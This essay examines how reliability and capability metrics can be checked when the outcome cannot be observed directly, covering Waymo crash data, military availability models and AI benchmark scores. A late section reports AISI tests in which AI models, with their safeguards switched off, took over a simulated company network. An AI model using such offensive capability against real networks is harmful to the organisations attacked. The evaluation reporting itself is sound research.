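All three outcomes have now occurred often enough to measure. Even the rarest, with 3 crashes, has a 95 per cent upper bound of 7.8 on its expected number, less than a seventh of the human figure.

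The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so even if Waymo's cars were no safer, they would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, a count of zero is much stronger evidence that the cars are safer.

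Waymo is assessing its own product, but it publishes the crash data, and its methods have passed peer review. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study by the US road safety institute IIHS, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. The human benchmark is uncertain because many crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo adjusts for this when it counts injuries but not for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

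Waymo includes deaths in the first row of the table but does not compare them separately, because they are so rare that it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Even 275 million miles would be enough only if there were no deaths. With one death, the same confidence would take about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 40 years at 4 million miles a week. A safer fleet would need even longer, because it would have fewer deaths to count.

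The figure that seemed unobservable in 2016 could be partly observed only after the cars were in service. Anyone deciding whether to allow the first driverless rides had to rely on other evidence.

### Changed conditions, changed software and linked trials

A system's operational profile is the mix of conditions and demands it meets in use. Failure-free trials are informative only about profiles similar to the one tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and the cities it covers have no appreciable snowfall, so the 271.3 million miles provide little evidence about driving on a freeway in winter.

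A software update raises a similar problem. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because each release alone would have too few, and it assesses every new release separately before using it. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the old version's miles can count towards a new version. They assume the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, as in the example above.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
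|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch. The assessor had direct grounds to believe that the old version met the engineering goal, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. The same figures apply if the cars move to another city with unchanged software.

The outcome of one trial may also depend on the outcome of another. For example, a safety monitor might make 100 decisions about each of 10,000 traffic situations without a failure. The upper bound on its failure probability is 3 in a million if the decisions are independent, but 3 in 10,000 if the decisions in each situation always succeed or fail together, because there are then effectively only 10,000 trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao,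 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where a failure on one run changes the chance of a failure on the next.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that treating a driverless car's successive decisions as independent is at best an approximation. They also show that if a log counts a monitor's failures without separating false alarms from missed hazards, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

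## How can a metric be checked when the thing it describes cannot be observed?

Nobody can observe a war before it happens, and no practical test can demonstrate a failure rate of one per billion hours. Analysts can still check such figures indirectly by testing parts of the calculation or applying all of it to something they can observe, though neither method tests exactly what the figure describes.

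### Inputs and intermediate results

The simplest check is to compare a model's inputs with records. If planners assume that repairing a part takes 10 days, they can look up how long recent repairs took. This can expose wrong numbers, like some of those behind the forecasts for Kadena, but it cannot reveal a cause of failure that the model leaves out. For example, a reactor model could have the right failure rate for every pump and still omit floods.

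Comparing a model's intermediate results with observations can expose errors that cancel out in the final figure. Chen (1989), in *F-15E Availability Model, Volume I*, describes a simulation that the US Air Force's test centre built before any operational squadron had the F-15E. The centre's analysts tried the simulation on a similar aircraft, the F-15C/D, and compared the results with six months of records from a wing in Florida.

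| Measure | Wing's records | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mission capable rate | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| Sorties ending with a critical failure | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| Aircraft with such failures repaired within 8 hours | 82.3% | 90.9% |
| Mean repair time (hours) | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The simulated mission capable rate was only one percentage point below the wing's actual rate. But nearly 18 per cent of the wing's broken aircraft were still waiting after eight hours, compared with 9 per cent in the simulation. The simulated repairs may have been faster because Chen assumed that mechanics could work on several faults at once and never ran short of ladders or power carts. Faster repairs should have made the simulated mission capable rate too high, so another error probably offset this one.

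The analysts had also adjusted the simulated stocks of critical spares until about as many aircraft were grounded for lack of parts as in the real wing, so some of the agreement was guaranteed. They could not check equipment that the F-15C/D did not carry, such as the F-15E's pods for navigating and finding targets at night. Tactical Air Command nevertheless accepted the simulation for use in testing the F-15E.

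### A second route or a second model

Analysts can also estimate the same quantity from different evidence, as they did with the shortage logs at Kadena and with accident counts for reactors. If the two estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, though the comparison alone does not show which. Agreement is stronger evidence when the estimates are more independent. Precursor analysis, for example, is only partly independent of the risk models it is supposed to check.

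A second method may test only part of what people want to know. Siu and colleagues record that, after Fukushima, critics complained that risk assessments gave much lower accident frequencies than the historical record and had not predicted the sequence of events at the plant. Accident counts can test the first complaint, but testing the second requires comparing the sequences in the models with real events.

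Comparing separately built models has similar limits. If two teams get the same answer, that answer probably does not depend much on the choices they made differently, but it may still depend on data and assumptions they share. For instance, both US laboratories that design nuclear explosives rely on data from the same past tests.

Disagreement between models gives a minimum size for the error. If two estimates differ by a factor of R, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of √R or more. The handbook predictions for the memory board described earlier differed by a factor of about 6,000, so at least one was wrong by a factor of 77 or more.

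### Exercises, past cases and milder events

A realistic exercise can test a whole calculation at once if analysts write down their prediction beforehand and choose a quantity they could easily get wrong. In Coronet Warrior, predicting the number of aircraft grounded each day would have been a harder test than predicting sorties. Even a perfect forecast of an exercise would not show how well the model would predict a war that differed from the plan, as Desert Storm did.

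In a hindcast, analysts apply a model to a past case and check whether it reproduces the outcome. They don't have to wait for the outcome, but they may already know it and adjust the model until it fits. Some hydrologists therefore split their records in two, fit the model to the first part and test it on the second. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually fits the second part poorly and the modellers adjust it again, so the second part is also used for fitting.

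They also cite a review of five studies that checked the predictions of hydrological models after enough time had passed. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the underground system or had not foreseen changes to it. In several cases, they had fitted the model to records too short to cover the natural range of conditions.

Analysts study near-accidents because milder events are more frequent than severe ones and so provide more data. But these data may reveal little about the step that turns a mild event into a severe one. Each of the two reactor pumps in the earlier example fails on 1 demand in 100. In 1,000 demands on the pair, operators would see about 20 pump failures, enough for a rough check of the individual failure rate. They would expect only about one double failure if 10 per cent of failures had a common cause,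 and 0.3 if 2 per cent did. The chance of seeing no double failure is 34 per cent in the first case and 74 per cent in the second. Such a record would hardly help them distinguish the two cases, although the computed accident frequency is nearly four times higher in the first.

### Scoring many forecasts together

It takes many results to check whether 80 per cent intervals are well calibrated. Suppose 50 weapons programmes each predict a range for their equipment's mean time between failures, register it before testing, and give it an 80 per cent chance of containing the test result. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 40 of the ranges should contain the result. If only 30 do, the forecasters were almost certainly overconfident, because well-calibrated forecasts with independent errors would do that badly only about one time in 1,000.

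Registering forecasts keeps bad ones from being left out of the record. The Army's table of SINCGARS radios includes all nine vendors, whereas the commercial and avionics predictions discussed earlier came from cases that engineers chose to publish.

A good score is evidence that a forecasting method works on average for the kind of case people eventually observe, but it does not show that any particular forecast is right. Forecasters who predict the results of peacetime equipment tests well may do much worse on wars, which rarely provide results to score.

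### Correcting a new prediction by past errors

A record of past errors can also improve the next prediction. Across the nine SINCGARS radios, the natural logarithm of the ratio of predicted to observed MTBF has a mean of 1.212 and a standard deviation of 1.537. The geometric mean of the ratios is therefore e^1.212, or about 3.4, so the predicted MTBF was typically about 3.4 times the observed MTBF.

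If a vendor now predicts 2,000 hours for a new radio, the corrected estimate is 2,000 / 3.36, or about 595 hours. The 80 per cent prediction interval is

595 × e^(±1.397 × 1.537 × √(1 + 1/9)) ≈ 60 to 5,700 hours

The 1.397 comes from Student's t distribution and accounts for estimating the spread from only nine radios. The square root accounts for uncertainty in the average error. On these figures, the radio has about a one in four chance of reaching the predicted 2,000 hours.

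This calculation assumes that the errors are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, and that the new radio can be treated as coming from the same population of products, vendors and tests as the other nine. We can partly check the method by leaving out each of the nine radios in turn and predicting its MTBF from the other eight. The 80 per cent interval contains the observed MTBF for seven of the nine, about as many as expected, though nine cases are too few for a strong test.

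Comparability is the more doubtful assumption. The office workstation mentioned earlier had a predicted MTBF of 7,800 hours. Adjusting that prediction for the errors found in the radios' predictions would give about 2,300 hours, with an upper limit of about 22,000, but the workstation achieved 92,000.

The interval for the new radio is wide, and the vendor's prediction narrows it only a little. Without the prediction, the observed MTBFs of the nine earlier radios would give an estimate of 575 hours, with an interval of roughly 40 to 7,800. Most of the information therefore comes from the earlier test.

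### From components to whole systems

When engineers cannot test a whole system, they often test a model of it in stages. They compare the model's predictions with measurements for single components, then for subsystems such as a radar or an engine, and finally for as much of the whole system as they can. This validation hierarchy takes advantage of cheap tests at the lower levels and helps engineers find the source of an error.

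Predictions that are accurate at one level may be inaccurate at the next, partly because small errors accumulate. Suppose a system needs all 50 of its components, which fail independently, and each has a predicted 99 per cent chance of working but a real chance of 98 per cent. Each component prediction is off by only one percentage point, but the system's predicted chance of working is 0.99^50, or 61 per cent, while its real chance is 0.98^50, or 36 per cent.

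Components also affect one another once connected. They may share a power supply, heat each other up or exchange data in incompatible forms, and testing each one separately will not show this. Most failures in the electronic systems surveyed earlier did not start in a component, so even validating every component perfectly would have missed them.

The US Department of Defense includes this hierarchy in its rules for models used in weapons testing. Its manual for test officials, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), calls for data from real tests at every level from subcomponents upwards. If data on the whole system are scarce, testers may need to validate each part of a model and all the connections between parts. When they combine several approved models, they must check that differing assumptions do not make the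 combined model's results wrong.

Testers must accredit a model before using its results in an official evaluation. DoD defines accreditation as the official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. The organisation responsible for the evaluation sets the criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. Testers then repeatedly predict, test and refine, and may not validate a model with data they used to create or fit it. The F-15E simulation would probably have had difficulty meeting that rule, because its analysts took inputs from the same six months of records they tested it against.

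Accreditation covers only the conditions for which testers have completed the checks. Where they have no test data, they can vary the inputs to see how much the answer changes, compare the model with a more detailed one, ask experts or extrapolate from physical laws. Under the manual, a lack of data may prevent accreditation, although the Pentagon's operational test office can waive the requirement. Testers must also quantify a model's uncertainty even when they cannot compare it with real data, and they can use methods such as a Fermi estimate, a rough but educated guess.

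Applying the rules also takes staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts at the operational test office, which reviews validation plans for the programmes it oversees. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 a month later, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons.

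### Judging validity by uncertainty

Nuclear engineers often have some data on components but none on the accident they want to predict. In *Probabilistic Validation Methodology for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2024) propose judging a simulation in such cases by how uncertain its prediction is and whether that uncertainty is acceptable for the decision being made.

The method has 14 steps. Analysts first list possible sources of error, including uncertain inputs, numerical approximations and the form of the model itself. They screen out the unimportant ones and calculate how the rest affect the prediction, working up from component models to the whole system. They keep random variation separate from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and use any available data to revise the results. They then compare the total uncertainty with a limit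 set in advance. If the total is too large, they rank its sources to decide what to study next.

Suppose a regulator will accept a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 a year. A computed range of 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 50,000 would pass, even though its ends differ by a factor of ten. A range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000 would not, because its upper end exceeds the limit, and the analysts would need better data or a better model. The precision they need depends on the decision, as it does when analysts compare margins with uncertainties for nuclear weapons.

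Like the published ranges for accident frequencies, the calculated uncertainty leaves out failures that nobody has thought of, so it could be small even when the model is seriously incomplete. Bui and colleagues accept a prediction only if the analysts have properly accounted for all the important sources of uncertainty, but without data on the whole system, the analysts cannot confirm that they have.

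Parts of the method are also unfinished. Its basic version assumes that models at the same level do not feed results to each other, so it cannot represent, for example, a fire and operators' actions that affect each other. Bui and colleagues have not yet developed a way to calculate the uncertainty that comes from a model's form when no validation data exist, which is when engineers most need the method. They first demonstrated the method by applying a fire simulation to a hypothetical risk assessment, which showed that analysts can carry out the steps but not that the resulting risk figure was accurate. They are now extending the method to an AI system that watches for fires in nuclear plants.

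### Can anyone verify a model?

Oreskes and colleagues object to the words "verification" and "validation" even when modellers have done all this work. In their example, someone promises to stay at home and work if it rains the next day. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the person's mother has died. The promise was sincere but did not cover every circumstance. Models of natural systems are incomplete in the same way, because they depend on properties nobody has fully measured and deliberately leave out some effects. When a prediction fails, it may be impossible to tell whether the central idea was wrong or an assumption about these properties or effects was.

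A successful prediction does not prove a model true. If someone stays home whenever it rains, finding them at home does not show that it is raining, because they may also be home on a sunny day. Similarly, different models can produce the same result, and two errors in one model can cancel out unnoticed. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can only partly confirm a model. A larger number and variety of successful tests strengthens the confirmation but cannot prove the model true.

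How much a successful test supports a model depends on how likely a flawed model would be to pass it. Suppose a sound model would match the data 90 per cent of the time and a flawed one 30 per cent. A match then triples the odds that the model is sound. But if the modellers keep adjusting a model until it fits, a flawed one will match almost as often as a sound one, and a match is hardly evidence that the model is sound. This is why the Pentagon has a rule against validating a model with the data used to fit it.

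Many modellers reply that a model need only be adequate for its purpose, not true. Oreskes and colleagues quote a group of hydrologists who wanted "engineering confidence" instead of certainty, and call their approach commendably honest. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes climate scientists applying a similar standard. They gave some climate models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities.

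This is a good reply to the demand for proof, since a buyer who only has to rank two radios does not need a perfect model of either. But Oreskes and colleagues counter that when researchers working on a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada argued that a model need only be adequate for showing that the site complied with federal regulations, they left open whether the regulations themselves were adequate. Another hydrologist suggested relaxing a performance standard if the model could not meet it, which raises the question of who decides what is acceptable.

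Anyone who calls a model adequate is predicting that its errors will be small enough for the intended use, and that prediction also needs evidence. Nobody can get that evidence directly for a repository that has to hold waste for thousands of years, so the claim that its model is adequate can be only partly confirmed.

### When a metric becomes a target

A check tests a metric as people used it at the time. If contracts or careers later depend on the metric, people may find ways to improve it without improving what it is supposed to measure. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. One example is the National Guard brigades that kept their training estimates at 42 days.

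Using a metric to choose between options can bias the chosen option's figure, even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten vendors sell radios that all have a true MTBF of 1,000 hours. Their predictions are right on average, but each has a random error, typically a factor of two in either direction. A buyer who picks the highest prediction will typically get a figure nearly three times too high. An earlier check of all ten predictions would have found no overall bias, so the buyer would not have learned from it that the highest one was biased.

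Vendors who know how the buyer uses the metric can make this worse. If the Army announced that it would divide every predicted MTBF by 3.4, vendors could compensate by choosing more favourable quality factors to raise their predictions. The correction would then be out of date, even though it was right for the data it came from.

A target can also remove the evidence people need to check it. Peter and colleagues describe how other sources of failure rates, such as independent experiments, gradually disappeared after the electronics handbook came into use. This was partly because many contracts cited the handbook and left contractors little freedom to use anything else. Engineers therefore had fewer independent figures to test the handbook's predictions against.

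A target can lead vendors to make real improvements. A vendor who redesigns a radio to win a contract may raise both its predicted and its observed MTBF, which is what the buyer wants. To tell whether the radio has improved or only the calculation, the buyer has to compare predictions with results again after the metric has started to affect contracts, preferably using a test that vendors cannot choose or prepare for.

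When an organisation replaces a metric that people had learned to manipulate, the new metric also needs its own test. GAO's comparisons from before 2010 tested commanders' estimates of training time in days, so they cannot show how well the Army's newer, task-based score predicts that time. To find out, the Army would have to record each unit's score before it mobilises and then measure how long the unit takes to train.

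## Do capability scores inferred for AI systems predict real work?

People who evaluate AI systems also rely on inferred figures. They give a model a set of test tasks, fit a curve to its successes and failures, and publish a number read from the curve. Two of the best-known are the time horizon from the US non-profit METR and the capabilities index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Both are easier to check than a core damage frequency because people start using new models for work as soon as companies release them.

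### Reading a time horizon from a curve

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives the model an even chance of success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, use the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

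where t is the average time of the people who succeeded at the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds falls by the same amount each time the task length doubles. There are four doublings between 15 minutes and four hours, so the odds are even after two, at one hour. That length is the model's time horizon, although the model has not attempted any one-hour tasks.

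A horizon is as easy to misread as an MTBF. A one-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works before it fails, and the model may finish the task in minutes. The figure also depends on which people METR times. When Kwa's team gave contractors some issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A task that takes a newcomer an hour might therefore take a maintainer between 3 and 12 minutes.

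An even chance of success is too low for most jobs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that models fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, which gives each model a half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR gave GPT-5, a model from August 2025, a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If its failure rate were constant throughout a task, GPT-5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 44 minutes and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of two minutes. METR's own curve put the 80 per cent horizon lower, at 25 minutes.

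Later analyses found that the failure rate seemed to decline as a task went on, and Ord changed his mind. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that horizon data cannot establish that the rate declines within individual tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours, so the failure rate for each task is constant. The model would still fail 27 per cent of the tasks in the first hour and only about 4 per cent of the surviving tasks in the ninth, because it would already have failed nearly all the hard ones. Evaluators need to run the same task many times to distinguish a real decline from the effect of mixing easy and hard tasks.

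### Too few long tasks

The curve is least certain for the strongest models, because evaluators have few tasks that those models fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and says the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction.

An invented example shows how sensitive the result can be. A model completes 90 per cent of one-hour tasks, and the ten longest tasks available each take people 16 hours.

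| 16-hour tasks completed | Fitted 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 30 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 91 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 1,800 hours |

If the system succeeds one more time, its estimated horizon becomes 20 times as long, because the curve is nearly flat and the analyst has to extend it far beyond the longest task.

METR's actual intervals are narrower than this but still wide. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI pointed out. METR's David Rein wrote that the measurement really is "extremely noisy".

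The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, completed about 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a fitted horizon of only 59 minutes, because failing every task of two to four hours pulled down the whole curve. The post warns against drawing large conclusions from results that depend on just 14 tasks.

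Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also outperformed METR's method at predicting results left out of the fitting.

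Adding longer tasks helps, but someone has to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that longer tasks are also less valid, since most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained. METR did add longer tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

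### Latent ability scores

Epoch AI's index takes its method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats ability as a latent quantity, one that nobody can observe directly but that explains the pattern of results. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program estimates all three together from a large table of results. METR takes a task's difficulty from human working time, whereas Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from how well AI models do on it.

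Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the scale needs fixed points. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope a of 0.1, the formula predicts scores of 27 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73 per cent for GPT-5. Newer models that scored 88, 95 and 98 per cent would have abilities of 160, 169 and 179. When scores are close to 100 per cent, a few wrongly graded answers can therefore look like a large difference in ability.

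The rankings appear fairly stable. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler version of the formula to a different set of tests, and its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with Epoch's. This suggests that the two scales measure something in common, but both come from benchmarks, so they could miss the same things. *Position* (2025) adds that estimates of latent ability depend on what the analyst assumes about capability, for example about how rewording a question affects the answer. Results based on different assumptions are not meaningfully comparable.

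### Developers, maintainers and office work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR of whether AI helps with real programming. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after finishing they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent.

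The time horizons may still have been right. A model can complete half of all one-hour tasks and still waste an expert's time, because the expert has to write instructions, check the result and fix failures. But anyone who used the horizons to predict usefulness would have made a bad forecast, as would anyone who relied on the developers' own impressions.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The tasks where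 AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing from the trial, and METR decided to change the design.

Other studies examine the code itself. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, in which a model changes the code and automated tests check whether the change works. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 changes by humans that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68 per cent of the human changes, so maintainers' decisions are inconsistent. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

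The comparison was harsh on the models in one respect, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a rejected change. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure of one half probably does not describe current ones. An earlier METR study of 18 tasks found a similar problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but none of the passing changes that METR reviewed was ready to merge.

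Newer models still fall short on some real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, not even the two at the top of its index. The index may still rank the models correctly, but a record score doesn't guarantee that a model will meet an employer's standard.

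Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of real task that OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam attributes the gap to the choice of test tasks, because tasks that a program can grade are usually tidier than ordinary work. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, and real work inside one company differs from METR's tasks. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that time horizons estimated from test tasks overstate the length of messier tasks that AI systems can handle.

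### Right once or right every time

A single average can hide how often a model changes its answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants.

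Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that always fails the same 3 per cent of questions and a model that has a 3 per cent chance of failing any question both score 97 per cent on a single try. Over four tries, the first answers 97 per cent of the questions correctly every time, and the second only 89 per cent. A user can learn to avoid the first model's weak spots but cannot predict when the second will fail. The distinction resembles the one between a batch of warheads with a few duds and a design that may not work at all.

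The exam's creators started only from questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, so the exam does not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

Measuring consistency can also change how models rank. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of reasoning about satellite images, put 226 questions to each model three times. DeepSeek Flash was right on 81 per cent of all tries and GPT-6.1 Terra on 78 per cent, but GPT-6.1 Terra was right all three times on 166 questions and DeepSeek Flash on only 154. Someone who can check each answer and try again might prefer DeepSeek Flash, but its greater variability is of little use to someone who has to trust the first answer.

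### What the tests measure

A better statistical fit cannot correct flaws in the benchmarks behind a capability score. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Most benchmark creators defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as reasoning. Two benchmarks labelled as tests of the same ability can therefore measure different ones.

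OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Its staff had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve reliably, and found serious flaws in 59 per cent of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the problem description did not mention. The leading models could also reproduce some of the original human fixes from memory, which means they had seen them in training.

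The flawed problems lower scores, while remembering the answers raises them. The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might score as low as 84 per cent, and a weaker one who remembered them could score higher. As scores approached 84 per cent, further gains were increasingly likely to reflect memory instead of skill.

The software that connects a model to a test can affect the score as much as the model does. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with one version of this software and 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard version, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Both scores are accurate for their test conditions, so a buyer would need to know which conditions were closer to the intended use.

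### A simulated company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network without human help. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 independent runs, the 95 per cent lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 78 per cent. This bound applies only to this network under these conditions.

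Several conditions made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was watching the network for intruders. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though it gave them no login credentials. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

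Other conditions may have held the models back. AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results, and it thinks the models can probably do more than it observed. The test therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the danger to a typical company. It is much more useful for comparing models, because the newer ones succeeded at something the older one could not do.

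### Have the trends forecast progress?

The main argument for fitted scores is that their trends have been useful for forecasting. AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance" but uses them to measure trends in autonomy. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Faisal puts the doubling time in November at roughly 3.6 months. So far, extending the recent trend would have been more accurate than predicting a slowdown.

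The longer trend, METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months, did worse. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, it would give about six hours by September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. If a working week is 40 hours, that forecast was too low by a factor of more than six, though it was still much closer than a forecast of no progress would have been.

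Forecasts of AI's cyber capabilities were also too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI cut this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then beat that projection as well. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its hardest network.

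Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff did not expect the substantial acceleration they found at Anthropic. On Epoch's index, progress since October 2025 was about twice as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times. That comparison depends on ten points at the top of the index representing as much progress as ten points lower down, and there isn't enough data to fully settle whether they do.

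Some forecasts were too high. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast that models would reach 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by that August, but a commenter on tdo's post put the best score at about 75 per cent. The OpenAI data that Naam describes also fell below extrapolations, but those data concerned real work, whereas most of the forecasts that proved too low concerned test results. A trend that predicts test scores well can still overstate how well a model will do real work.

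It is also easy to declare a forecast wrong too soon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* discusses its author's January 2026 prediction that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, and the author, who later joined METR, thought the forecast had been much too cautious. METR's November update gave a horizon of a working week, which is close to 40 hours. The median was therefore too low, but the forecast had given this outcome a reasonable chance.

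## Can rates of rare harmful behaviour by AI systems be estimated before release?

A typical benchmark records what a model does in a few hundred or a few thousand attempts, far fewer than the number of conversations it has after release. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in ten million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a case. If users hold 100 million conversations a day, the behaviour will occur about ten times a day.

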